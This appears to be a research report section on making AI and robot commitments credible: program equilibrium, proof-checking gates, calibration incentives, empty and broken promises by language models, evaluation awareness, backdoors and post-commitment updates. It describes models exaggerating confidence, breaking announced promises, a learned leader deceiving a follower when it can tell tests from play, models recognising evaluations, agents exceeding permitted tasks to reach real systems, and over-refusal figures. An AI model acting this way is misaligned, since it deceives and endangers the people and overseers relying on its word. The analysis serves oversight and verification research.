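In some games, the leader needs to commit to both a strategy and payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one in which the leader gets 0 with no commitment, at most 0 by committing to only one of the two, and one third by committing to both. They also show that a computer can find the best combination efficiently when there is one follower with known payoffs. With two or more followers who respond simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, so it may be difficult even for a cell with one robot and two operators.

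### Programs that read programs

The leader's program is itself a commitment if the other player can read it and nobody can change it afterwards. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action.

Suppose two robots can each help the other. A robot that helps loses 1 point, and the other robot gains 3. If both help, each gets 2, but this is a prisoner's dilemma, so in the ordinary game neither helps and both get 0. Now suppose both designers submit a program that helps if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) attributes this program to McAfee. The two programs match, so both robots help and get 2 each. A designer who submits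 a different program gets no help, and so at most 0. Neither designer gains by switching, even though the robots meet only once.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support every outcome the players' strategies can produce that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues (2010) reached a similar result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* for more general devices, which can make a player's action depend on the other player's device. Players in their model can always play the original game without a device. They proved that a single set of simple devices is enough to reach all such outcomes in a two-player game.

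These theorems identify the outcomes that commitment can support but don't predict which one will occur. In the work cell, the robot can secure 2 points and the human 0.5. Conditional commitments could therefore support (3, 1), with the robot's points listed first, but also (3.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5). The last is worse for the human than no commitment and no better for the robot. *Safe Pareto Improvements* notes that work on program games has focused on such equilibria rather than on what happens when the players fail to settle on the same one.

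Comparing programs letter by letter is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two versions of the matching program with a trivial difference between them would not cooperate with each other. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Another cooperates at once with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of nested simulations ends after nine on average, and both cooperate.

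The original idea works badly for neural networks. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but alters the file of weights, so a matching program would reject it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this kind of problem a "representational bottleneck". A network's behaviour is spread over millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Proofs are hard to obtain too. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide what arbitrary programs will do, and Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation avoids the need for a proof, since it only requires running the network, but the network must then behave in the simulation as it would in the cell.

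Lin and colleagues propose writing policies as ordinary source code that language models can read. A language model receives the other player's code, writes a reply, and improves that reply using the scores and error messages from test runs. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The agents in these tasks mostly want the same result, so the tests show that a language model can read a policy and adapt to it, but not that it would spot a clause written to mislead it.

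A human operator can't submit a program, but only needs to be able to read the robot's program before choosing what to do. A line such as "if the parts are clear, go to the bench" is enough, provided the robot actually runs it. Schlegel and Sun note that program equilibrium has problems when somebody can modify the code after inspection. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine. It can use remote attestation to give outsiders cryptographic evidence of exactly which code it is running. Researchers have broken into such environments by observing timing and memory use, so these environments make tampering harder but not impossible.

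### A gate that checks proofs

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a way to bind an AI agent without reading its program. The parties write a contract in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment. A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and everything the contract protects. The agent can act only through a fixed list of tools, and each call must come with a proof that it will comply with the clauses.

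1. It reads the state of the system and publishes the part that the agent may see.
2. The agent requests a call and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock itself writes down the statement that needs proving, and a small program checks whether the proof establishes it. Meanwhile the Airlock keeps running its own control routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract.
4. If the proof is correct and still up to date, the Airlock runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.
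5. The Airlock runs its control routine, reads the state again and returns to the beginning, unless the contract has ended.

Each tool has a model, $D(i,s,s')$, which is true if a call with input $i$ from state $s$ could pass through state $s'$. If $C$ stands for the clauses, the agent has to prove that

$$\exists s'\ D(i,s,s')\quad\text{and}\quad \forall s'\ \bigl(D(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

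The left half means that the model covers the call, and the right half means that nothing the model allows would break a clause. Since the agent doesn't see everything, the proof must hold for every state that fits what it can see, and for any changes the control routine might make before the call runs.

The main example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because no rating is on record, and when the agent requests one, the rating is 5. Later, an email instructs the agent to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock blocks that too. No valid proof exists for either call, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the bribe or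 the trick. When the bookings are complete and the visa has arrived, the agent proves this and the Airlock releases a 300-euro payment that it has held since the start.

The central theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant of the contract, whatever the agent requests. This follows because the contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and both the control routine and every call with a valid proof preserve them. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The travel session is an illustration, and they haven't yet tested the system with working agents or measured how often agents could find the proofs in time, and at what cost.

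The theorem's premises concern everything around the agent, but they don't require anyone to trust the agent itself. The table applies these premises to a work cell.

| What the guarantee assumes | What it would mean in the work cell |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug can't let a false statement through |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen during a call | The model of "assist" includes slips, stops and people walking past |
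| The contract starts properly and the control routine keeps to the clauses | The arm does nothing forbidden between calls |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it has checked | Nobody can change the arm's target after the check |
| The recorded state describes the world | If the record shows a loose panel, the panel is loose |
| The clauses express what the parties want | Holding the panel badly counts as a breach |
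| The agent has no other way to act | The planner can't reach the arm through another controller |

Engineers can check most of this once and then change the planner as often as they like. That is an advantage over program equilibrium, because a neural network is no harder to bind this way than a short program.

A gate can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act. In computer science terms, it guarantees safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but not liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "The robot will come to the bench" is a liveness property. The closest clause a gate can enforce is that the robot takes no job from its queue while the parts are clear and the panel is loose. This is a software version of the interlock from the beginning of the section. It removes the 4 points for staying, so a planner that loses more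 by waiting than by assisting will come to the bench.

A deadline strengthens the clause. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a contract with a deadline starts either its settlement procedure or its termination in time, even if the agent does nothing. Termination could refund the operator from a deposit, as with a bond. The designers could also write the trip to the bench into the control routine, which the Airlock runs by itself. The operator would then rely on that routine instead of the planner's choice.

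### Confidence as a promise

The Airlock checks what an action would do, but not whether an agent's account of itself is true. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that must state how confident it is before it acts. A human or institution fixes a threshold in advance and approves the action if the stated confidence reaches it. The overseer is therefore the Stackelberg leader here. The agent's reward has one part for accurate confidence and another for actions that get approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that no policy can fully achieve all of the following:

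- helpfulness, which means always choosing the action with the highest task reward
- calibration, which means stating the true probability of success every time
- autonomy, which means that the overseer approves every action

The proof needs only one kind of task, in which the most helpful action has a chance of success below the threshold, say 0.6 when the threshold is 0.8. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports 0.6, so the overseer refuses. The agent can avoid the refusal by exaggerating the chance of success, which gives up calibration, or by choosing a safer but less useful action, which gives up helpfulness.

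Exaggeration often pays. Suppose calibration has weight $w_C$ in the reward and autonomy has weight $w_A$, and the score for calibration falls with the square of the error. An agent whose true chance of success is $p$ gains by reporting the threshold $r$ whenever

$$w_A R > w_C\,(r-p)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task. With $R=1$ and the numbers above, it exaggerates if autonomy has more than 4 per cent of the weight of calibration. The overseer can catch this by comparing reports with results, but the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. By the paper's formula, about 150 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.2 with 5 per cent error rates, and about 600 to detect one of 0.1. In experiments with three families of language models, the predicted effects appeared.

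An operator in the work cell starts the joint job if the robot displays at least a 0.5 chance of coming to the bench. The robot gains 2 points whenever the operator starts the job, so a robot whose true chance is 0.3 would tend to display 0.5 unless the penalty for an error were large enough.

In one of the two solutions Lovén and colleagues offer, the agent follows a policy fixed in advance. It reports truthfully, acts alone on the tasks it can do reliably, and hands the rest to a competent delegate. This preserves helpfulness and calibration, but the agent gives up some autonomy. Like the Stackelberg model, the theorem assumes that the commitment is binding. It requires a technology that blocks or cancels every departure from the policy, and Lovén and colleagues state that the agent's incentives don't provide one. An Airlock could supply part of this technology by refusing actions outside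 the agreed set, but no proof about the effects of an action can show that a reported 0.6 is true.

The other option is to have a separate component report the confidence, with no reward for autonomy. In the work cell, a scheduling program that gained nothing from the operator's choice could display the chance that the robot will come. This seems more practical than policing exaggeration, because it removes the reason to exaggerate. The component would still need the same information as the planner, and small errors near the threshold would lead to some wrong decisions.

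### Sensors, contact and effort

A gate such as the Airlock works well for a payment or a passport, because it can keep the item in custody and every change has to pass through it. The position of a panel can't be kept in custody, since it changes whenever a gripper slips or somebody bumps the bench, and the Airlock can detect the change only through its sensors.

When the measured quantity can change only at a limited speed, a safety margin can make up for the delay between readings. Suppose a clause requires half a metre between the moving arm and the operator's hand, the hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, and the Airlock reads the distance every tenth of a second. The distance can shrink by 0.2 metres between readings, so the control routine has to step in at 0.7 metres, plus an allowance for braking and sensor error. With one reading per second, it would have to step in at 2.5 metres,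 and the robot could hardly work at the bench. Ciliberto and colleagues connect this case with barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a moving system inside a safe region.

Proofs are too slow for fine movements, because an agent needs seconds to prepare a request and an arm adjusts its motion many times a second. A gate is therefore better suited to controlling which job the robot takes next, and an ordinary safety controller can handle the movement.

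Contact is harder to guarantee. An accurate model of the gripper must allow for slipping, so the clause "the panel stays still until it is fastened" cannot be proved, and the gate refuses every attempt to assist. A designer who leaves slipping out of the model gets the proof, but the guarantee is false whenever the gripper slips. The gate can instead enforce that the robot neither opens the gripper nor returns to its queue before the panel is fastened. This covers the robot's choices, where it has an incentive to break its commitment, but whether the panel stays still depends on the quality of the gripper.

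Effort raises a similar problem. If a clause requires a grip of at least 40 newtons, a planner penalized for every newton will supply exactly 40, just as a robot required to give a minimum level of assistance will give only the minimum. "Hold it as firmly as the job needs" is closer to what the operator wants, but no sensor measures that directly. The parties to a proof-carrying contract can appoint an expert for such questions, for instance a vision model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as the truth. The planner then has a reason to satisfy the expert, even when doing so doesn't help the operator.

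If the deposit depends only on the result, the factory doesn't have to measure effort. It could take 1 point from the robot's score whenever the panel isn't fastened by a deadline, and credit it to the operator. But the operator would then get 1 point whether or not the job was finished, and would have no reason to fasten the panel. If the factory credits the operator with only half of the forfeited point, the operator still prefers a finished job, and the robot still loses as much as it would gain by breaking its commitment. The joint job is then worth starting if the operator thinks the robot is at least one third likely to come, instead of one half.

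## What can be verified about a learned agent

Locks, bonds and gates act on a robot from outside. If none of them covers a promise, the operator has to rely on the robot's learned policy, which is stored as numbers in a neural network, not as written rules. Saying that the robot will keep its commitment to assist then involves four claims, which an inspector would check in different ways.

1. **Ability.** The robot can do what it has promised, at the time when it will have to.
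2. **Anchoring.** It has taken the step that makes the promise real, such as entering the joint job in its schedule.
3. **Policy.** Its policy chooses to assist once the parts are clear, even though the queue would earn it 1 point more.
4. **Likeness.** It behaves on the factory floor as it did under test.

An inspector can settle questions of ability and anchoring before anyone relies on a robot's promise, by comparing the promise with the robot's software and log. Checking the policy requires tests or a proof. Likeness is the hardest to check because it concerns future jobs.

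### Promises an agent cannot carry out

A robot might display "I will assist at three o'clock" even though its software contains no such job or it is due to shut down at two. Language-model assistants often make promises of this kind. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if it concerns an action after the agent's current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back, and the runtime is the software that determines when the agent runs. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty promise if it says it will send a reminder tomorrow.

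A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, because it won't be running at the right time, or because the action must be done by someone it can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. A promise is unanchored if the agent has the right tool but doesn't call it, and a false action claim is a statement that something was done when no tool did it. A checker can detect all of these from a single reply and a description of the agent's setup, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps its promise.

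One study tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 293 requests to do things like set reminders, call back or remember facts for next time. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters each. They had no tools in one setup and basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator, in another. Three more setups each added either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. With no tools and no information about the runtime, 45.9 per cent of responses failed. Most of these contained an empty promise, and the rest, 8.7 per cent of all responses, claimed an action that had not happened. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, had a failure rate of only 4.4 per cent. The rate was low mostly because the model declined requests or explained how users could get the result themselves.

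GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own, so the comparison between the two kinds of model is imperfect. The automatic checker also raised false alarms. After allowing for them, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate of the open-weight models at no less than 31.5 per cent. They wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these failed more often than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, of which 26.2 per cent failed. For models of this size, the failure rate seems to be between a quarter and a half.

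They then tried three fixes. The first adds a few facts about the runtime to the model's instructions. The second adds a card that tells the model to call the right tool or decline the request. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request the model could have carried out.

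| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Facts about the runtime help a model avoid promising things it can't do, but none of the three fixes makes it use a scheduler it has. Rewriting removes the promise from the reply rather than making it true.

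For an operator in the work cell, that is still an improvement. If the robot refuses to promise help it could have given, the operator works alone and gets 1 point, the same as from a kept promise, but an operator who believes an empty promise gets 0. Over-refusal reduces only the robot's payoff, from 3 to 2, so a designer who cares about the operator should accept a lot of it.

A passed check for anchoring shows only that the agent called a suitable tool. The checker doesn't compare the details, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. An inspector in the work cell should therefore check that the schedule names the right bench and time. Even a correct entry doesn't bind the robot, because a planner that can add a job to its schedule can usually delete it.

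### Promises that it pays to break

Even if the robot is able to come and has scheduled the job, its policy may still keep it at the queue, where it gets 4 points instead of 3. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave in this position, using six games in which players publicly announce an action and then choose one privately. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive dish that the others help pay for. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, departed from the announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 29.4 to 68.2 per cent.

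Shi and colleagues also sorted the breaches by who gained from them. Models broke their commitments 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so could raise their own payoff without reducing the group's welfare, and 38.4 per cent of the time when a profitable breach would harm the group. The lower rate looks like some consideration for others, but it would not necessarily protect the operator. In the work cell, a breach moves 1 point from the human to the robot, which leaves the human with nothing and the total unchanged at 4. If the sum of the payoffs measures the group's welfare, this breach counts as harmless.

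Two features of the experiment probably raised the rates. The models broke promises that the researchers had assigned to them, and the prompts told them to maximise their payoff. A model that follows such a prompt behaves like the planner in the work cell, so the study supports the theoretical point that a bare announcement doesn't bind a player who maximises payoff. It provides little evidence about a model instructed to keep its word.

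In most of the 20,428 cases where a model broke a promise, its written reasoning showed little or no sign that it recognized the breach, according to ratings by another language model. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an intention to deceive would have missed most of these cases.

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let three models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. The plans gave more warning in this study. In the games with the most breaches, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plan. However, the plan is also text that the model generates, and it may not reflect what determines the action.

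How often agents broke their promises depended heavily on the game. Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2 per cent of its promises in one game and 98.6 per cent in another. The rates also changed from round to round. In groups of only Claude Opus 4.6, the agents broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6 per cent in the second, whereas GPT-5.2 broke more promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the rounds went on. Some broken promises did no harm. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off than in the Nash equilibrium.

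A breach rate describes a model in a particular game at a particular stage, so a manufacturer could not list one on a robot's data sheet and expect it to hold in every work cell.

### A leader that knew when it was being questioned

The Stackelberg model assumes that the follower knows the leader's policy. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a procedure that resembles testing, in which each training episode has two phases. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts over several steps without seeing everything that matters.

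1. In the response phase, a program that controls the follower asks the leader's policy what it would do after various histories of the game. The follower adapts to the answers, and the leader gets no reward.
2. In the reward phase, a new game begins. The leader plays against the follower's adapted policy, which no longer changes, and collects its reward.

The leader's policy may depend on the history of the game but must not depend on the phase, so the same history must lead to the same action probabilities whether the leader is answering a question or playing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule is also the leader's best commitment against that follower. Because both phases use the same policy, the follower has adapted to the leader it will meet, and the leader's average reward equals the value of its commitment.

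The researchers also tested what happens when the leader can tell the phases apart. They used five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Leader defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player sees only the other's previous action. A deterministic leader's policy therefore specifies three actions, one for the first round, one for after the follower cooperates and one for after it defects, which allows eight different policies. The follower had learned a good reply to each policy. Before every game, it asked the leader three questions, one for each action in the policy. Some leaders saw only the history of the game, while others also received a signal that distinguished questions from play.

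Without the signal, every trained leader averaged −0.8 points a round. The best deterministic commitment, defecting in the first round and then copying the follower's last action, yields the same average. The follower's best reply is to always cooperate, so the leader gets 0 in the first round and −1 in each of the other four. With the signal, every trained leader averaged 0, which is possible only if it defects in every round while the follower cooperates. The leader's answers had induced the follower to cooperate, and the leader then played a different policy.

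| | Leader, per round | Follower, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | −2 | −2 |
| Best deterministic commitment, kept | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Signal visible to the leader | 0 | −3 |

The follower would have been better off ignoring the answers and defecting. The leader learned to deceive from its reward and one extra input, without being programmed to do so. The result was the same in all 25 runs at each of the four learning rates.

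Gerstgrasser and colleagues hide the signal that tells the leader whether it is in the response phase or the reward phase. If the leader could see it, the follower would respond to one policy and then play against another, so the outcome would not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their theorem requires this condition, and so does an inspection, because a test job in the work cell is like a question in the response phase and an ordinary shift is like the reward phase. A designer can remove the signal in a simulator, but a real robot may have inputs that reveal the same thing, such as the date, an inspector in the camera's view or a queue that somebody has emptied for the test.

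Their rule requires the same behaviour after the same observations, but a test with an inspector in view produces different observations from a normal shift. A policy could therefore satisfy the rule and still assist only when an inspector is in view.

If a policy is deterministic and few situations can arise, an inspector can try them all. Three questions revealed the leader's whole policy in the prisoner's dilemma. A robot that uses camera images could face more situations than anyone could test, so the inspector has to generalise from a sample.

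### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the robot has promised to assist in $n$ test jobs and has kept its promise every time. If its true breach rate is $r$, and the jobs are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest breach rate that the record doesn't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is close for large $n$ and too pessimistic for small ones.

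| Tests without a breach | Highest breach rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An engineer needs thousands of tests to show that a robot arm almost never hits anybody, but five tests are enough for the operator in the work cell, who needs only a one-half chance that the robot will help.

But the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the jobs people will rely on the robot to do. Shi and colleagues' repeated games show how badly this assumption can fail. In Weakest Link, where the lowest effort in the group determines everybody's reward, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1,000 announcements and breached none of them. If those observations had been independent, they would have put the breach rate below 0.3 per cent. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to give up some reward for the whole group, the same model broke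 61.9 per cent of its promises.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of real jobs that are unlike anything in the tests, and suppose the worst, that the robot never assists on those. With 95 per cent confidence, its overall rate of assistance is then at least

$$(1-\lambda)\Bigl(1-\frac{3}{n}\Bigr).$$

If 60 per cent of real jobs are unlike the tests, 300 clean tests guarantee a rate of only 39.6 per cent, which is too low for the operator. Running 3,000 tests raises this to only 40.0 per cent. If only 30 per cent of real jobs are unlike the tests, the original 300 tests guarantee 69.3 per cent. Making the tests more like real jobs therefore raises the guaranteed rate much more here than running more of them.

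Likeness doesn't have to be perfect, and there is a way to say how good it must be. Suppose somebody shows a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, equal numbers of test jobs and real jobs. Let $a$ be the highest accuracy with which any classifier could tell them apart from the robot's own inputs. The robot's policy could itself serve as a classifier, by guessing "test" whenever the robot assists. Its accuracy would be

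$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(A_{\text{test}}-A_{\text{use}}),$$

where $A_{\text{test}}$ and $A_{\text{use}}$ are the rates of assistance in tests and in use. This can't exceed $a$, so the two rates can differ by at most $2a-1$. After 300 clean tests, the rate in use is therefore at least $0.99-(2a-1)$, which is above one half as long as $a$ is below about 0.745. The operator can rely on the tests if even the best classifier would be wrong at least 26 per cent of the time.

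That requirement is lenient, but an inspector can't easily show that the robot meets it. If one classifier fails to separate the tests from real jobs, a better one might still succeed. A single carelessly included input can also be enough to separate them. For example, if the robot's inputs include the date and all the tests took place before delivery, a classifier could tell tests from real jobs every time.

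### Models that notice tests

Language models can often recognise a test, and the most important tests seem to be the easiest to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated coding environment and ran tasks in it that its staff had given to a real coding assistant. It then showed models pairs of records, one from the simulation and one from real use, and asked which was the test (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The best model was right only 62 per cent of the time. Models were much better at telling the simulation from ordinary use when the simulated tasks gave a model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The institute found no sabotage, but this result is less reassuring because models could tell these tests from ordinary use.

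The work cell has the same problem. An inspector can easily copy an ordinary job with a short queue, but jobs with a long queue reveal more about the agent. If long queues are rare in normal work, the agent may be able to tell from one that it is being tested.

Developers have found that recognising a test affects what models do. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for this effect in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the records, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a good objection, because an inspector would need to know both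 to correct a test result.

Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable substitute for watching it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity exercise in which a model went beyond its permitted task and affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43. UK AISI replayed the situation in a simulation with seven models. Six of them often continued with an action that, when asked about it separately, they described as harmful to real people. Likewise, a robot that answers "yes" when the operator asks whether it would come to the bench has shown only how it answers the question.

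Newer models from the same developer behaved better in the institute's wider tests, but they also recognised tests more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A model can also treat real work as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems. So a policy that is careless in simulations is also dangerous in use, and inspectors shouldn't dismiss a breach in a test because the robot had classified the situation as a test.

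The software around a model can also change how the model behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same surrounding software raised one model's score on one test measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. An inspector should therefore test the complete robot, with the planner, prompts, sensors and schedule that the operator will work with.

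The most direct way to make tests resemble use is to run them during real work. A factory could pick ordinary joint jobs at random during real shifts and have a colleague stand by, out of the robot's view, to hold the panel if the robot stays away. Nothing would mark these jobs as tests beforehand, and the operator would not lose a point if the robot failed. The results would apply to the jobs that occur in that factory, as long as the jobs and the policy stay the same.

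### What a proof can cover

Unlike testing on a sample, a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that occur only in use. Formal verification of a neural network starts with the network's exact weights, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample.

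Suppose a very small network decides whether the robot assists. Let $c$ be 1 if the parts are clear and 0 if they aren't, and let $q$ be the number of jobs in the queue. The robot assists if

$$D = 1.5\,c-\max(0,\ 0.1q-1)$$

is greater than zero. The second term is a typical unit in a neural network, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. If the parts are clear and the queue has at most 20 jobs, this term is between 0 and 1, so $D$ is at least 0.5. That proves that the robot assists in every such situation. If the range extends to 30 jobs, the term can reach 2 and $D$ can fall to −0.5, and the verifier reports a queue of 30 as a counterexample. The robot in fact stays away whenever 25 or more jobs are waiting. Any number of tests with shorter queues would have missed this.

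Real verifiers work similarly. They calculate the range of values each layer of the network can produce, and when the ranges are too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into cases according to which units are active. With $k$ such units there can be up to $2^k$ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is fast for all of them. They still proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units each. Later tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters if the set of inputs is small, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one.

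If a robot's policy takes a few measured quantities as inputs, it might be possible to prove that the robot will "assist whenever the parts are clear." If the policy takes camera images, the verifier would first have to define the set of all images that show clear parts, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixels. The problem is worse for a language model that plans the robot's work, because "keeps its promises" has no agreed translation into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The proof also covers only the network. If a sensor reports that the parts are still in the way, $c$ is 0, and the robot may stay at its queue without contradicting the proof.

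Someone who trains a network can also deliberately hide a breach in it. A backdoor is a concealed rule that changes a network's output when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that can't be found efficiently by trying inputs. An efficient test would not find even one input on which the network differs from a clean version. For some kinds of network, even an inspector who has the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the two versions apart.

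This rules out an efficient, general procedure that could certify any network from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular network over a limited set of inputs, and it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors. The leader in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, had learned to respond to a signal that the researchers knew about, so they could have exposed this behavior by asking the same question twice, once with the signal on and once with it off. An inspector can test any suspicious input in the same way, such as the date or queue length, but with a planted backdoor only the trainer knows which input to change.

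If a robot's supplier has a reason to hide something, the operator therefore can't rely only on inspecting the network. The operator has to either trust whoever trained it or use an external gate that checks each action, regardless of what the network contains.

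## Who may change or cancel the commitment

An operator who trusts the robot's developer must also trust the developer not to retrain it before the joint job ends. So far, this report has treated the robot as a single leader that makes a promise and then keeps or breaks it. In a real work cell, several parties share that role. A model selects each action, a developer can retrain or replace the model, and the firm that runs the cell writes the model's instructions. The binding condition fails if any of them can revise the commitment after the human has cleared the parts.

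### Delegation as a commitment

Strategic delegation means giving a decision to an agent with different incentives so that other players respond to the agent's incentives instead of one's own. Schelling's examples include an extortionist who sends sadists to collect the money, which makes the threat of violence believable even when violence brings no profit. In the 1980s, economists applied the idea to firms. Owners who pay a manager for sales as well as profit can commit the firm to a higher output than they would choose themselves.

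A factory can do the same with a planner. Suppose the factory adds 1.5 points to the planner's score whenever the robot assists with a joint job. Once the parts are clear, the planner gets 4.5 points for assisting and 4 for staying at its queue, so it sends the robot to the bench. A human who knows this starts the joint job. The bonus exists only in the software, and by the factory's own measure, which excludes the bonus, the result is 3 points instead of 2.

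The planner now has no incentive to break the promise, but the factory would still gain a point by deleting the bonus after the human had cleared the parts. Delegation therefore makes the robot's promise credible only if the human has reason to think that the factory will not alter the planner.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people delegated their decisions to autonomous agents. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment because participants couldn't change course during the game. Factory engineers who can edit the score during a shift can still change course. According to the review, delegation can also lead to more selfish behaviour, and a factory could just as easily install a planner that assists only half the time.

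### What frozen weights leave open

Garrido-Merchán, who lists the credibility of learned systems among the open problems, writes that "a leader that can be retrained is not committed." That is the argument for treating frozen weights as a commitment, but the robot's behaviour also depends on several other things that people or software can change.

| What changes | How the robot could end up at its queue | Who can change it |
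|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new line gives the queue priority | The firm |
| Memory | The record of the promise disappears | The firm or the robot's own software |
| Tools | An update removes the command for holding panels | The firm or a supplier |
| Model | A successor runs under the same name | The developer |

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out that many advanced robot models run on the supplier's servers, and that suppliers replace them on their own schedules. They know of no robotics incident caused by such a replacement. They describe ASPIRE, an Nvidia system that writes new robot skills from records of its own work and keeps those that pass its tests. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4 to 31 per cent without human involvement. A robot like this could change its behaviour even if its weights stayed the same. *An Economy of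 AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent might gain a strategic advantage by choosing not to store new information, and that information could include a promise.

Let $u$ be the probability that the policy changes after the human starts the joint job and before the robot is due to help. Suppose the old policy always assists and the new one always stays at the queue. The chance that the robot comes is then $1-u$, which still has to be at least one half, so the human should start the joint job only if

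$$u\le\tfrac12.$$

Even if tests of the old policy predict its behaviour in use, they say nothing about $u$.

If updates arrive at random, on average once every 40 working hours, the chance of one during a ten-minute wait is about 0.4 per cent, rising to one half after about 28 working hours. Random updates therefore hardly matter for the next joint job, but they undermine a promise about next week. A firm that chooses when to update the system poses a greater risk. Retraining usually takes hours, whereas somebody can rewrite an instruction in seconds, so freezing the weights blocks only the slowest way to break a promise about the next ten minutes.

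The designer can instead delay any change to the weights, instructions, memory or tools that would affect a joint job until that job is finished. This brings $u$ close to zero for each job and still lets the developer improve the robot between jobs.

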